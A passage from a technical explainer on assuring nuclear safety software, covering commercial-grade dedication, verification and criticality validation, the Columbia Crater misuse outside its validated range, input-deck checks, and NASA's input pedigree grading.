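Part 21 does not require anyone to report an error to the NRC if it creates no hazard. A fault that makes doses look too high, for example, may only waste money. The reporting rule for emergency cooling calculations is stricter because it counts errors in both directions. Power Magazine does not list Part 21 among the regulations affected by the NRC's proposed changes of July 2026. It does list Part 50, which contains Appendix B, the quality requirements the NRC uses to assess software from outside.

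### Accepting a commercial program

Much engineering software comes from companies that have never worked under Appendix B and serve mostly non-nuclear customers. A nuclear operator can still use this software for safety-related work through commercial-grade dedication, in which the operator gathers enough evidence to treat it as equivalent to software made under a nuclear quality programme.

The NRC concluded that software can qualify for dedication because a buyer can check afterwards, through audits, examinations and tests, whether the developer carried out proper verification and validation. This had been in doubt because Part 21 has, since 1995, excluded any item whose defects can only be found by inspecting it during manufacture, and software seemed to fit this exclusion. EPRI later wrote its guideline in response to findings by the NRC and the utilities' joint procurement committee,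 and to a lack of guidance on classifying this sort of software. The NRC (2016) endorsed the guideline in Regulatory Guide 1.231. According to *Regulatory Guide 1.231* (Jackson, 2017), the endorsement covers only the safety-related use of commercial design and analysis programs, although EPRI's method is broader.

#### Choosing what to check

In EPRI's process, engineers first identify the exact version, build and release of the program, then decide whether it performs a safety-related function. They mainly ask whether they will use it to design or analyse safety equipment, whether someone will independently verify its results every time, and whether a failure could stop the equipment from doing its job. The operator can buy a safety-related program as a basic component if its supplier has an approved nuclear quality programme, but otherwise has to dedicate it.

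The engineers next consider how the program could fail and derive its "critical characteristics", the properties that they must verify to be reasonably confident that it will do its job. EPRI groups these as follows:

- **Physical characteristics** matter little for software. EPRI's only example is the format of the disc or other medium.
- **Performance characteristics** include the accuracy of the output, the range of valid inputs and the units in which results appear.
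- **Dependability characteristics** concern how the developer built the program, such as its coding practices, its control of versions, the thoroughness of its tests and the skills of its staff.

Each characteristic needs an acceptance criterion, such as accuracy within plus or minus a stated percentage, or tests for at least 95% of the requirements. The buyer often does not know the code well enough to match every conceivable fault with a characteristic. EPRI therefore recommends verifying accuracy in the real operating environment, for every type of calculation the buyer intends to do and over the whole intended range of inputs. If the results are accurate, a hidden fault probably does not affect the intended use, but a new type of calculation needs new evidence.

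#### Four ways to check it

| Method | What the buyer does | Difficulty with software |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Special tests and inspections | Tests the program after delivery | The buyer sees only the finished product |
| 2. Commercial-grade survey | Visits the supplier and checks whether its quality controls work | The supplier may refuse |
| 3. Source verification | Watches key steps while the supplier develops the program | Development has usually finished before the buyer arrives |
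| 4. Performance record | Considers how the product and its supplier have done so far | A good record elsewhere may not cover the buyer's use |

The buyer can combine these methods. The NRC attaches conditions to the use of surveys and performance records, and EPRI uses performance records mainly to decide how rigorously to apply the other methods. A buyer with access to the supplier's development records can rely more on the quality built into the program. Otherwise, most of the evidence has to come from tests.

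In an EPRI example, an engineer wants a program to calculate stresses in pipes. The results will determine the design of pipe supports in a reactor's cooling system, and the calculations are too complex to verify by hand. The program is therefore safety-related, but its developer allows neither a survey nor source verification. The engineer works with specialists to write several test scenarios for each type of calculation, with input values inside and outside the permitted ranges. They determine the acceptable results beforehand by other means and run the tests on the computer where the program will be used. On delivery, someone also checks that the name and version match the order.

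The record of the dedication should include the program's safety functions, the analysis of how it could fail, the critical characteristics and the reasons for choosing them, and the result of each check. EPRI wants it to be clear enough for another person with similar training to reach the same conclusions. Together with the program, the record forms the baseline for later changes. Whoever dedicates the program also takes on the duty under Part 21 to evaluate its faults and report defects, a duty the commercial supplier never accepted.

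Operators had long accepted software through their own quality programmes, mainly on the basis of verification and validation. The NRC thought this might not be enough, because the documents might not connect the tested functions with the plant's safety functions or show how the program could fail. Dedication makes that connection, but it does not establish whether the program is a sensible choice, which EPRI insists specialists must decide before dedication starts.

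### The toolbox codes

DOE created its registry of "toolbox" codes, which spares its sites from each having to accept the same widely used program, in response to criticism by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. In a technical report in 2000, the board described sites that used codes for unsuitable problems or ran them with incorrect input data, and found that quality assurance, guidance and training varied from site to site. The board made a formal recommendation in 2002, and DOE responded in March 2003 by selecting six codes on the advice of a group it had set up to review safety analysis software. ALOHA and EPIcode calculate the spread and effects of chemical releases, and GENII and MACCS2 do the same for radioactive releases. CFAST models fires. MELCOR can simulate whole reactor accidents, but DOE selected it for a narrower purpose, to estimate how much of the material released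 inside a building escapes.

The department chose the codes before it had examined their quality assurance in detail, and acknowledged that many candidates had an uncertain history in this respect. Under the 2003 plan, a code had to go through a "gap analysis" before it formally became a toolbox code:

1. The developer sends in the documents, estimates the work needed to write any that are missing, and discloses known errors.
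2. An evaluator from outside the developer's organisation compares the documents and practices with criteria based on NQA-1. The evaluator must have used the code and must understand how it fits into accident analysis.
3. If the developer cannot supply the information, the evaluator turns to older documents, journal articles, previous reviews and comparisons with other codes.
4. The department uses the resulting list of gaps to plan and schedule improvements.
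5. A central registry maintains and controls the accepted codes, while the developers keep technical responsibility for them.

Even before these reviews, the department could see that none of the six codes fully complied with the criteria, although the documentation for most of them cited at least one of the main standards. The department's 2004 gap analysis of MACCS2 recommended improvements to the code's quality assurance but concluded that the code served its intended purpose. It reported no evidence that errors in the code had made any facility less safe.

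In its 2025 letter, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board wrote that completing the plan had significantly improved the department's approach to safety software. This is an expert opinion rather than a measurement, but it is more credible because the board was the programme's original critic.

Inclusion in the DOE toolbox does not automatically qualify a code for safety-related work outside the department. EPRI uses all six codes as examples of programs that a commercial plant must treat as commercial-grade, unless it buys them from a supplier that works under Appendix B and accepts the duty to report defects. An engineer at a commercial plant may therefore have to dedicate MACCS2 before using it for safety-related work, even if DOE sites already rely on the same version.

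### Whether the paperwork is worth it

Many scientists who write software object that this documentation takes a lot of effort and does not find errors. Someone who spends a month writing a requirements document could have spent it testing, and in research the requirements may become clear only once the code exists.

There is some evidence for this. In *A Document-Driven Method for Certifying Scientific Computing Software for Use in Nuclear Safety Analysis* (2016), Smith and Koothoor re-examined an older program that calculates temperatures in a nuclear fuel pin, as a case study in certification. They found 27 places where the documentation was incomplete or inconsistent, but no errors in the code. The history of the toolbox also supports this, since the board's complaints included unsuitable uses and incorrect inputs, which even a perfect design document would not have prevented.

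But a single program that happened to be correct cannot show how often documentation reveals errors in programs that have them. The lack of known harm from MACCS2 is also weak evidence, because the accident that would expose an error may never happen.

The better reply is that most of these documents have other purposes. In the dust example, a user found E-7, not a reviewer. The error log and version records then reduced the work from 400 calculations to nine. Without them, the site might never have learned which of its decisions were wrong. The 27 problems in the fuel pin documentation also matter because a later developer who relied on an inconsistent description could easily introduce an error into error-free code.

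This defence works much better for some documents than for others. Version records and error logs take little effort to keep and are very hard to reconstruct later. Requirements are most useful if developers write them before the code. If they write them years afterwards to satisfy an evaluator, the requirements will probably describe what the program already does, and the program will pass every test against them. *Debunking the Myth that Upfront Requirements are Infeasible for Scientific Computing Software* (2019) rejects the common claim that scientific programmers cannot write requirements in advance.

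Others have tried to reduce the effort involved. *Continuous Integration, In-Code Documentation, and Automation for Nuclear Quality Assurance Conformance* (2021), cited in *State of the Practice for Medical Imaging Software* (2024), deals with keeping documentation inside the code and automating the checks. A system that runs all the tests after every change and stores the results with the version number produces much of the paper trail automatically. It would almost certainly have exposed the mismatch between versions 3.1 and 3.2.

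The department's contractors wanted simpler rules. *Better Application of DOE O 414 to All Software* (2021), a paper from EFCOG, the contractors' joint working group, proposed a single set of high-level requirements for all software, which sites would apply according to risk. The orders of 2024 and 2026 moved in this direction by leaving out the ten activities. This lets a site drop documents that nobody reads, but it also lets the site drop the version records, and the department will have to catch that when it reviews the site's quality programme.

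## Testing a code against mathematics and measurement

Engineers can use version records to identify which code produced an answer. To judge whether the answer is right, they need to compare it with a mathematical result, such as the known exact solution to a problem (verification), or with measurements (validation).

Nuclear criticality safety is a good field for explaining both because it centers on one number. Uranium or plutonium outside a reactor, for example in a storage tank, must never sustain a chain reaction. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another fission. If k is below 1, a chain reaction dies out. If k is exactly 1, it sustains itself, and the tank is "critical". If a code calculates 0.97 for a tank whose true k is 1.01, people nearby could receive a fatal dose of radiation.

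### Solutions known in advance

Many simulation codes divide space into cells and calculate one value for each cell. Their answers are slightly wrong even if the program has no mistakes, because a row of cells only approximates a smooth curve. A tester therefore has to check whether the error shrinks at the right rate as the cells get smaller.

Realistic equations rarely have exact solutions, but testers can choose a solution and work backwards from it. For example, suppose a bar generates heat inside and both ends are held at a temperature of zero. With a conductivity of 1, in suitable units, the temperature u at position x obeys −u″ = q, where q is the heat generated at that point. The tester picks u = sin(πx), which is zero at both ends, and differentiates it twice to get q = π² sin(πx). Given this q as input, the code should return the sine curve, with a temperature of exactly 1 in the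 middle of the bar.

The table shows what a standard method calculates for the middle of the bar. In the last column, a programming mistake makes the conductivity 10% too high.

| Cells in the bar | Correct code | Code with the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.053 | 0.957 |
| 8 | 1.013 | 0.921 |
| 16 | 1.003 | 0.912 |

The correct code's error falls to about a quarter each time the cell size is halved, as it should with this method. The faulty code converges just as smoothly, but to the wrong value, 0.909. Its answer is most accurate on the coarsest grid, because two errors partly cancel there. Without the exact solution, a tester would have no reason to suspect the results in the second column.

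The NRC's *Determination of Bias and Bias Uncertainty for Criticality Safety Computational Methods*, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory wrote for the agency in 2025, also suggests running inputs that are designed to fail. A site installing a code usually just runs the developer's sample problems and compares the results with those supplied. Matching results show that the copy behaves like the original, including any mistakes.

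### Refining the grid

For a real tank there is no exact solution to compare with, but engineers can still see how the answer changes from grid to grid. Suppose a code calculates k as 0.920, 0.960 and 0.970 on three grids, each twice as fine as the one before. The first refinement changes the answer by 0.040 and the second by 0.010, a quarter as much. The "observed order" p is the power of 2 that gives this ratio:

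p = log₂(0.040 / 0.010) = log₂ 4 = 2

If the pattern continues, further refinements will add 0.010/4, then 0.010/16, and so on. These add up to 0.010/3, so the extrapolated value is

k ≈ 0.970 + 0.010 / (2² − 1) ≈ 0.973.

An observed order of 2 is reassuring if the method's theoretical order is also 2. An observed order of 0.7 might mean that the grids are too coarse for the error to shrink at the theoretical rate, or that the program contains a mistake, perhaps in how it treats the edges of the tank. Even a good result is an estimate rather than a proof. Patrick Roache, an engineer who did much to standardise these checks, proposed multiplying the estimated remaining error by a safety factor, typically 1.25 when three grids are available. Here that gives an uncertainty of about 0.004 for the result on the finest grid.

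Most criticality codes avoid this kind of grid by using the Monte Carlo method, which follows many simulated neutrons through random collisions. Their answers have a statistical uncertainty instead, and following four times as many neutrons roughly halves it.

### Nine packages, one data set

In *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?* (1994), Les Hatton and Andy Roberts tried to find out how often working scientific programs contain mistakes that such tests should have caught. They chose seismic data processing, which oil companies use to turn recorded echoes into pictures of the rock underground. Different companies had independently developed about 15 commercial packages for this, all in Fortran and from the same or similar published algorithms. Hatton and Roberts compared nine of them, using the same input data and user settings for each.

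The packages should have agreed almost to the precision of the computer's arithmetic, but the average difference between them grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code the data passed through. Hatton later described agreement falling from six significant figures to one or two. The differences were not random, so averaging the packages' results would not have removed them. Some of the disagreement went away when the researchers reported obvious flaws to the developers.

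This does not give an error rate for reactor codes. The packages are more than 30 years old, and some of the differences may have come from reasonable choices that the published algorithms left open. But seismic processing had better than average quality standards for its time, with dedicated quality assurance staff and large test data sets, and the companies' own tests had evidently still missed many differences.

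Comparing codes works well for finding errors. If two codes disagree on a well-defined problem, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because both codes may contain the same wrong formula or faulty data.

### The criticality limit

A verified code can still calculate the wrong k, mainly because physicists know only approximately how likely neutrons are to cause fission or be absorbed in each material. Validation measures the combined effect of these errors. The main US standard for validation is the American Nuclear Society's voluntary *Validation of Neutron Transport Methods for Nuclear Criticality Safety Calculations* (2017), or ANSI/ANS-8.24, which the society reaffirmed in 2023. The NRC's *Guide for Validation of Nuclear Criticality Safety Calculational Methodology* (2001), or NUREG/CR-6698, provides equations and worked examples.

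Laboratories have carried out thousands of critical experiments, in which they carefully brought an arrangement of uranium or plutonium to k = 1. An engineer models some of these experiments with the code and sees how far the results are from 1. The highest k that the engineer may then accept for a real tank is

limit = 1 − bias − bias uncertainty − administrative margin.

With a bias of 0.005, a bias uncertainty of 0.010 and an administrative margin of 0.05, the limit is 0.935.

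| Number | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Bias, 0.005 | On average, the code calculated 0.995 for experiments that were really at 1 |
| Bias uncertainty, 0.010 | The results scattered around that average, and there were only so many experiments |
| Administrative margin, 0.05 | The site chose it to cover errors that nobody has thought of, and has to justify it |

The bias is the amount by which the code calculates too low. If the code calculates too high, the 2001 guide sets the bias to zero, so the site gets no credit for the error. The standard allows credit if the experiments closely resemble the application, but the NRC has generally not accepted such credit. Oak Ridge's report explains the agency's worry that a site might overestimate how far its code calculates too high, but points out that underestimating how far a code calculates too low is just as unsafe. The agency's rule is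 still sensible as a default, since ignoring a small bias changes the result very little.

The tank's k also has to stay below the limit after the engineer adds two standard deviations for the statistical uncertainty of the Monte Carlo calculation. A result of 0.930 with a standard deviation of 0.002 passes because the total is 0.934. If the standard deviation is 0.003, the total is 0.936, which fails, and the engineer has to run the code for longer or change the tank.

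The tank in the grid example fails clearly at 0.973, but an engineer who had used only the coarsest grid would have calculated 0.920 and accepted the tank. In its 2025 report, the NRC warns that additional margin in the validation cannot make up for an inaccurate calculation.

#### The bias and its uncertainty

The NRC's 2001 guide works through a sample of 25 experiments in which the code's bias varies with the number of hydrogen atoms per atom of uranium-235. A line fitted to the calculated k values is about 0.006 too high at the lowest ratio and 0.018 too low at the highest. The average k is 0.9998, which suggests almost no bias, but it doesn't reflect this trend. For a very dilute solution, where this ratio is high, the engineer should use the value from the line.

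The bias uncertainty depends on the spread of the results, which is 0.0106 in the sample, and on the number of experiments. The guide multiplies the spread by a factor chosen to give 95% confidence that 95% of similar systems would have a calculated k above the resulting value. For 25 experiments the factor is 2.292, so the uncertainty is 0.024. With the same spread, the uncertainty would have been 0.031 for 10 experiments and 0.022 for 50.

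This factor assumes that the results follow a normal distribution. The sample barely passes the guide's test for this, scoring 0.9182 against a minimum of 0.918. If the engineer uses the weighted average in the test instead of the ordinary one, the score is 0.9177 and the sample fails. The engineer then has to start from the lowest single result and subtract a further margin. After the same allowances for safety and for conditions beyond the experiments, the limit is 0.926 if the sample passes and 0.910 if it fails. The seemingly minor choice of average can therefore change the limit by 0.016, which is more than the bias and bias uncertainty of the earlier example combined.

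#### The administrative margin

The 0.05 figure is conventional and is not calculated from data in either the standard or the guide. It matches the regulation for fuel storage at US power reactors, 10 CFR 50.68, which limits k to 0.95 if the racks are flooded with pure water. The 2001 guide allows a smaller value, down to 0.02, if the site can justify it.

The justification should consider how quickly k rises when something physical changes. NRC staff guidance in the Federal Register (2006) distinguishes the margin in k from the margin in the system itself, such as litres of solution or centimetres of spacing. In the NRC's example, a container half an inch out of tolerance would change k by 0.01, and anyone would notice an error that large, so a margin of 0.02 is reasonable. If the only safeguard were a written instruction that an operator could misread, the margin would have to be larger.

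Whisper, a program from Los Alamos National Laboratory, adds 0.005 to the margin to allow for undetected errors in the neutron code itself. According to the NRC report, this goes beyond the standard. It seems a reasonable precaution given Hatton's results, although the figure of 0.005 is also a judgement.

#### Choosing the experiments

The bias is only meaningful if the experiments resemble the tank in the ways that affect neutrons, such as the materials, their arrangement and the neutrons' energy. For example, for uranium containing 90% uranium-235, the 2001 guide suggests using experiments whose uranium contains between 80% and 100%. If the tank's properties fall more than 10% outside the range of the data, the site should normally add experiments.

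Validating a code against experiments is getting harder. The American Nuclear Society explains in the foreword to its standard that most of the existing experiments date from a time when the industry handled different materials in different ways, and that fewer now focus on current or planned operations. Calculations for used reactor fuel are difficult to validate because the fuel contains many substances that were absent from the experiments. If one of these substances absorbs neutrons, the engineer can leave it out of the model, which raises the calculated k. If the result still passes, no one needs to validate the absorber. Otherwise the site has to estimate how wrong the data for that substance could be and add a margin.

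Discarding the experiments with the worst results loosens the limit, so engineers may also be tempted to do it. Under the NRC report, they may exclude an experiment for a technical reason, such as a lack of similarity to the tank, but never just to obtain a less restrictive limit. The validation report should list every exclusion and its justification. Each new version of the code needs a new validation.

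### The NRC's process for accident codes

A model of a reactor accident is much harder to validate than a model of a tank, because dozens of physical processes interact and there is no full-size test to compare with. In Regulatory Guide 1.203, *Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), the NRC describes an acceptable way to develop and assess an evaluation model, which includes the code and everything else used in the calculation. Like other regulatory guides, the guide is not binding, but an applicant who uses a different method has to convince the NRC that the method is good enough.

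The process has 20 steps in four elements.

| Element | Steps | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Requirements | 1–4 | States the purpose, chooses the results that matter and ranks the physical phenomena |
| 2. Assessment base | 5–9 | Collects experiments, checks how well they represent the full-size plant and estimates their measurement errors |
| 3. Evaluation model | 10–12 | Plans and builds the model |
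| 4. Adequacy | 13–20 | Tests the parts of the model and then the whole, and determines its bias and uncertainty |

To produce the ranking, experts list the phenomena in each phase of the accident and rate how strongly each affects the chosen results, such as the peak temperature of the cladding. Just after a large pipe breaks, the flow through the break and the heat stored in the fuel would rank high. Later, when emergency water rises through the core, the cooling of the hot cladding by steam and droplets becomes more important. Developers need good experiments and an accurate model for phenomena that rank high, but a rough approximation may be enough for those that rank low.

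Making the ranking and collecting the data before building the model also makes it harder for the developer to pick experiments that happen to suit the finished code. But the ranking relies on expert judgement, so if nobody thinks of a phenomenon, no one will look for an experiment on it.

Some experiments isolate one phenomenon, such as the cooling of a single heated rod. Others use a scaled-down model of the whole plant to show how the phenomena interact. Japan's Large Scale Test Facility, for instance, has the full height of a reactor system but only 1/48 of its volume. Its cross-section is therefore 48 times smaller and its diameter about seven times smaller, so each litre of water touches about seven times as much metal wall. Hot walls release heat into the water, and the experiment exaggerates this effect. The developer has to identify such distortions and decide whether they matter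 for the phenomena that rank high.

In the last element, the developer assesses individual formulas in the code and then the complete model. These formulas are fitted to experiments and represent things that the code's grid is too coarse to resolve, such as the friction between steam and water. The developer examines where each formula came from, how accurate it is and whether it holds at full size. The developer then runs the complete model against the scaled-down plants, because formulas that are accurate individually can still give a poor result together.

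The last step is the adequacy decision. If the model is good enough for its stated purpose, the developer can use it to analyse the plant. If not, the developer returns to the element that caused the problem, perhaps to improve a formula or obtain more data. The NRC then reviews whether the model is adequate for the accident in question, including how the developer estimated the uncertainty. There is no universal pass mark. A temperature error of 100 °F may be acceptable in a plant that stays 500 °F below the limit but not in one that stays only 50 °F below it.

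Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, followed such a process for its FULL SPECTRUM LOCA method, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Earlier realistic methods dealt specifically with large pipe breaks, and the company wanted one that covered breaks of every size. Setting that purpose in the first step added work to the later steps, because small breaks involve different phenomena and need different experiments.

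### Crater and the Columbia foam strike

A code's validation domain is the range of conditions in which someone has compared its results with measurements. A code will usually accept inputs far outside this domain and calculate an answer that looks like any other.

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the launch of the space shuttle Columbia, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers tried to estimate the damage with Crater, a program built around an equation fitted to impact tests. Crater used properties such as a projectile's size, density and speed to calculate how deeply it would dig into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Engineers normally used the program for small debris, mostly ice from the tank.

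The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that Crater had been validated for projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches. The first estimate for the foam was 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as much. The engineers' slide for managers compared the 3 cubic inches with a larger figure, 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times as much. The engineer who ran the program had used it only twice before.

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the wing underneath. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small projectiles and did not account for a denser layer at the bottom of each tile. They concluded that the tiles would probably hold.

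Their reasoning depended on the same tests. The evidence that Crater was conservative came from small projectiles, so it applied no better to a 1,200-cubic-inch piece of foam than the rest of the validation did. A code's safety margin is validated only for the range of conditions in which it was tested.

Crater also applied only to tiles, whereas the board concluded that the foam had broken a reinforced-carbon panel on the wing's leading edge. For these panels the engineers had a separate model based on ice impacts, which predicted that ice would break through if it struck at more than 15 degrees. The foam might have struck at up to 21 degrees, but the engineers judged that it would not break through because foam is less dense than ice. Because of the damage, Columbia broke apart during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. In July, investigators fired a 1.67-pound piece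 of foam at a leading-edge panel and made a hole about 16 inches across.

Blaming a program for the accident would be unfair, since the board also criticised managers who turned down requests for photographs of the wing. Those photographs might have settled the question better than any calculation. But the slide shows that the engineers knew how far outside the test data they were working. If a rule had required analysts to report such a result as unvalidated, alarming or not, managers might have found it harder to refuse the photographs.

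### Gaps inside the tested range

A new case can fall within the range of the tested cases on one measure and outside it on another that nobody plotted. That can make it harder to see that the case is outside the validation domain than it is with a projectile 400 times too large.

The NRC report gives an example with two groups of experiments on highly enriched uranium. One group used uranium dissolved in ordinary water, in which neutrons slow down before causing fission, and the other used solid metal, in which they stay fast. The code calculated k too low by 0.0038 on average for the solutions and too high by 0.0012 for the metal. Oak Ridge's analysts then tested the code on an experiment with uranium dissolved in heavy water, in which neutrons had energies between those of the two groups. A line drawn through all the data predicted that the calculated k would be too low by 0.0022, but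 it was too low by 0.0125.

Because heavy water contains deuterium instead of ordinary hydrogen, the heavy-water calculation depended on nuclear data that the other experiments had barely tested. A graph of neutron energy didn't show this difference, so the case looked like safe interpolation. The prediction's error of about 0.010 would have fit within an administrative margin of 0.05, but it would have used up half of the minimum margin of 0.02.

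Combining the solution and metal experiments also gives a misleading average. It suggests that the code underestimates k by only 0.0013, about a third of the correct figure for solutions. Adding experiments can therefore make a validation worse if they do not resemble the application. Newer software can help detect this by calculating how sensitive k is to each piece of nuclear data, in both the experiment and the application, and measuring how closely the two sets of sensitivities match. But the match depends on estimates of how uncertain the nuclear data are, and updates to those estimates have changed which experiments count as similar.

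### Codes fitted to their own tests

Adjusting a coefficient to fit the experiments can hide missing physics as well as coding errors.

Suppose a hot metal rod in a room at 300 kelvin loses heat by warming the gas around it and by radiation, and its surface radiates half as well as an ideal one. A developer leaves radiation out of the code. All the tests take place at about 1,400 kelvin, where radiation carries away most of the heat, so the code's rod cools too slowly. The developer assumes that the coefficient for heating the gas is too low and raises it from 20 to 119 watts per square metre per kelvin. The code now matches every test. But as the rod cools, radiation falls off much faster than the heat lost to the gas. At 700 kelvin, the code removes more than three times as much heat as the real rod loses. It therefore calculates temperatures that are too low, which is unsafe if the rod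 is nuclear fuel.

Developers cannot avoid fitting altogether, since many formulas in accident codes come from experiments, but they can reserve some of the data only for the final comparison. The reserved data works best as a test the first time it is used. If the code fails, the developer changes it and tries the same data again, and after a few rounds that data has become part of the fitting too. The same thing can happen with an LLM judge if someone keeps rewriting its instructions until its marks match the experts'.

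Blind exercises are a stronger test. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency has organised international exercises in which teams receive the description of an experiment and submit their calculations before they see the measurements, so they cannot adjust them to fit. The exercises test the teams as well as the codes, because people who model the same experiment with the same code can submit quite different results.

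## Verifying the inputs

When teams using the same code get different results, the cause is usually their inputs. Verification and validation cannot find input mistakes, because they test the code with other input decks. The Department of Energy wrote in 2005 that software quality assurance cannot address the risks from faulty data or human processes, only how the software reacts to them. A code can reject a negative pipe diameter, but it will accept 10 inches for a pipe that is 8.5 inches wide. The NRC's *Licensee Qualification for Performing Safety Analyses in Support of Licensing Actions* (1983) traced a large percentage of the errors in safety analyses to users rather than codes.

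An input check compares the entries in the deck with their sources and then tests whether they make sense together.

### What is in a deck

A deck for a reactor accident can contain thousands of numbers. The analyst who prepares it signs it, and so does a second engineer who had no part in preparing it. It also makes sense to get a signature from someone who knows the source data. Titles and procedures vary, but a site could divide the work like this:

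| Item | Source | What the second engineer checks | Who else signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | As-built drawings and pipe specifications | Areas, volumes and heights, recalculated from the dimensions | Plant design engineer |
| Material data | Supplier's data sheets or published tables | Value, unit and temperature range | Fuel or materials engineer |
| Initial conditions | Operating limits and plant records | Whether the values suit the purpose of the calculation | Reactor operations engineer |
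| Model options | Code manual and the approved description of the method | Every switch, including those left at their defaults | Lead safety analyst |
| Calculation cells | User guidelines and the decks used for validation | Layout, total volume and heights | Specialist in the code |

**Geometry.** A "10-inch" pipe with the thick wall used at high pressure (schedule 160) is 8.5 inches wide inside. An analyst who enters 10 makes the flow area 38% too large. The analyst also needs drawings that show the plant as it is now, since an operator may have rerouted a pipe after the original design.

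**Material data.** Most material properties change with temperature. If a table of cladding properties stops at 1,500 °F and the accident reaches 2,000 °F, the code may extend the curve or keep using the last value. The engineer has to find out which it does and whether the result is reasonable.

An analyst reproducing an experiment enters the measured initial conditions, but a licensing analysis usually needs less favourable ones. Appendix K, for example, normally requires applicants to assume 102% of the licensed power to allow for measurement error, so an input deck that exactly matches the control room's readings could be wrong.

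**Model options.** Appendix K requires applicants to model the steam reaction inside burst cladding. Suppose a code has a switch for this reaction that is off by default. If the input deck doesn't set the switch, the calculation will leave out the reaction, and an engineer who reads only the deck will see nothing wrong. The engineer needs a list of all the options in effect, including defaults.

**Calculation cells.** The safest cell layout for an accident code is one that resembles the layout in the validation decks. Smaller cells are not always better, because developers may have fitted the code's formulas using cells of a certain size. The volumes of the cells should add up to the volume of water in the plant, and the rises and falls around any closed loop of pipe should add up to zero. If that sum is off by 10 centimetres, the code calculates a false pressure difference that can push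 water around the loop even when every pump is off.

### Ways of finding errors

The most thorough method is to compare the deck line by line with the drawings and data sheets. The second engineer should calculate each entry before looking at the analyst's figure, because it is easy to agree with a number already on the page. This is slow, so the analyst should speed it up by recording the source document and page for every entry.

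Software can do part of the work by rejecting values outside a permitted range, finding missing entries and, if each number has a unit next to it, converting units. NASA's handbook on models and simulations (2026) describes another common method, in which the program logs all its inputs, including anything the user selected with a mouse, and someone compares the log with the intended inputs. This reveals typing errors, such as 17.3 for 1.73.

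Analysts can also run the deck without simulating an accident until the temperatures and flows settle, then compare them with plant measurements. A disagreement shows that something is wrong, but agreement is less informative because analysts often adjust uncertain coefficients to get it. With the 10-inch entry, the calculated pressure loss in the pipe would be too small. The analyst could make the steady-state run match the plant by more than doubling the friction coefficient, but the pipe would still hold too much water, and a complete break would still have 38% too much area. The second engineer should therefore ask for the reason behind every adjustment.

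In a sensitivity run, the analyst changes one input slightly and repeats the calculation. Suppose a 5% change in one flow area moves the peak cladding temperature by 40 °F, while a 5% change in a pipe wall's thickness moves it by less than 1 °F. The flow area then deserves much more attention. NASA suggests identifying the most influential inputs to reduce the effort of assessing them all. However, changing inputs one at a time can miss pairs of inputs that affect the result only when both change.

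Once everyone has signed, the site should lock the deck. It can store the file as read-only with a version number and a checksum, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anyone alters a character. Each result should list the checksum. Analysts still need to vary some inputs, such as the size of the break, but can put these changes in a small separate file that someone else can check in a few minutes.

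### A conductivity in the wrong unit

NASA warns that units can get mixed when a system combines American parts, described in US customary units, with French parts, described in metric units. Suppose a French supplier's data sheet gives the thermal conductivity of its reactor fuel as 3.0 watts per metre per kelvin. An analyst is preparing the input deck for an American plant, using a code that reads conductivity in Btu per hour per foot per degree Fahrenheit. The analyst enters 3.0 instead of the correct value, 1.73.

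In a cylindrical pellet that produces heat evenly, the average temperature exceeds the surface temperature by

q / (8πk),

where q is the heat produced per metre of fuel and k is the conductivity. The table shows the effect of the mistake if q is 20,000 watts per metre.

| Entry in the deck | Conductivity in metric units | Average temperature above the surface |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 (correct) | 3.0 | 265 °C |
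| 3.0 (wrong) | 5.2 | 153 °C |

The calculated pellet temperatures are on average 112 °C too low, so the simulated pellets store too little heat when the pipe breaks. The code will probably underestimate the peak cladding temperature, which is an error in the unsafe direction.

The code passes all its verification tests because it solves the equation correctly. It also passes validation because the input decks for those experiments had the right conductivity. An automatic range check accepts 3.0 if the range is wide enough to cover several kinds of fuel. The log shows 3.0, which is what the analyst meant to type. Even the steady-state run matches the plant, because all the heat still reaches the water whatever the temperature of the pellets, and the plant has no thermometers inside the pellets.

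An engineer who compares the input deck with the data sheet can find the error in a minute, but only by checking the unit as well as the number. A sensitivity run would show that the conductivity is worth checking, but it would not reveal the error.

### How NASA grades input data

An entry can match its source exactly even if the source itself is a guess. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), the current revision of NASA-STD-7009, addresses this by grading where data came from. NASA developed the standard in response to a 2004 report that followed the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The current revision contains 43 requirements and eleven credibility factors, of which five concern the model as its developers release it and six concern a particular result.

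| Factor | Applies to | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Data pedigree | Model | Where did the data used to build the model come from? |
| Verification | Model | Did the developers implement it correctly? |
| Validation | Model | Does it agree with the real system, or with a similar one? |
| Use assessment | Result | Is this a permitted use, and how close is it to earlier ones? |
| Input pedigree | Result | Where did the data for this calculation come from? |
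| Uncertainty characterisation | Result | What are the sources of uncertainty, and how do they affect the result? |
| Results robustness | Result | How well does the team know which inputs change the result most? |
| Technical review | Each separately | Who reviewed the work, and how independent were they? |
| Process and product management | Each separately | How well did the team control its work and files? |

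Each factor has a level from 0 to 4, with no partial credit. NASA advises against combining the levels, so excellent verification cannot make up for poor inputs. An earlier version of the scale had eight factors, including one for people's qualifications, which analysts now report separately.

The levels for input pedigree apply to the whole set of inputs, but the table illustrates them with just one, the time a valve takes to close. The evidence in the last column is invented.

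| Level | What NASA requires | Evidence for the valve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | "5 seconds", with no source |
| 1 | Some inputs traceable to informal documents, and known sources for all significant ones | An engineer's email says about 5 seconds |
| 2 | Most inputs traceable to formal documents, with at least estimated uncertainties for all | The purchase specification says 5 seconds, and an engineer estimates the uncertainty at 1 second |
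| 3 | All inputs traceable to a sufficiently representative source, with acceptable accuracy, precision and uncertainty for the significant ones | The manufacturer measured 4.6 ± 0.2 seconds on a valve of the same type |
| 4 | All inputs fully traceable to the real system, all with acceptable accuracy, precision and uncertainty | The site measured 4.8 ± 0.1 seconds on the installed valve |

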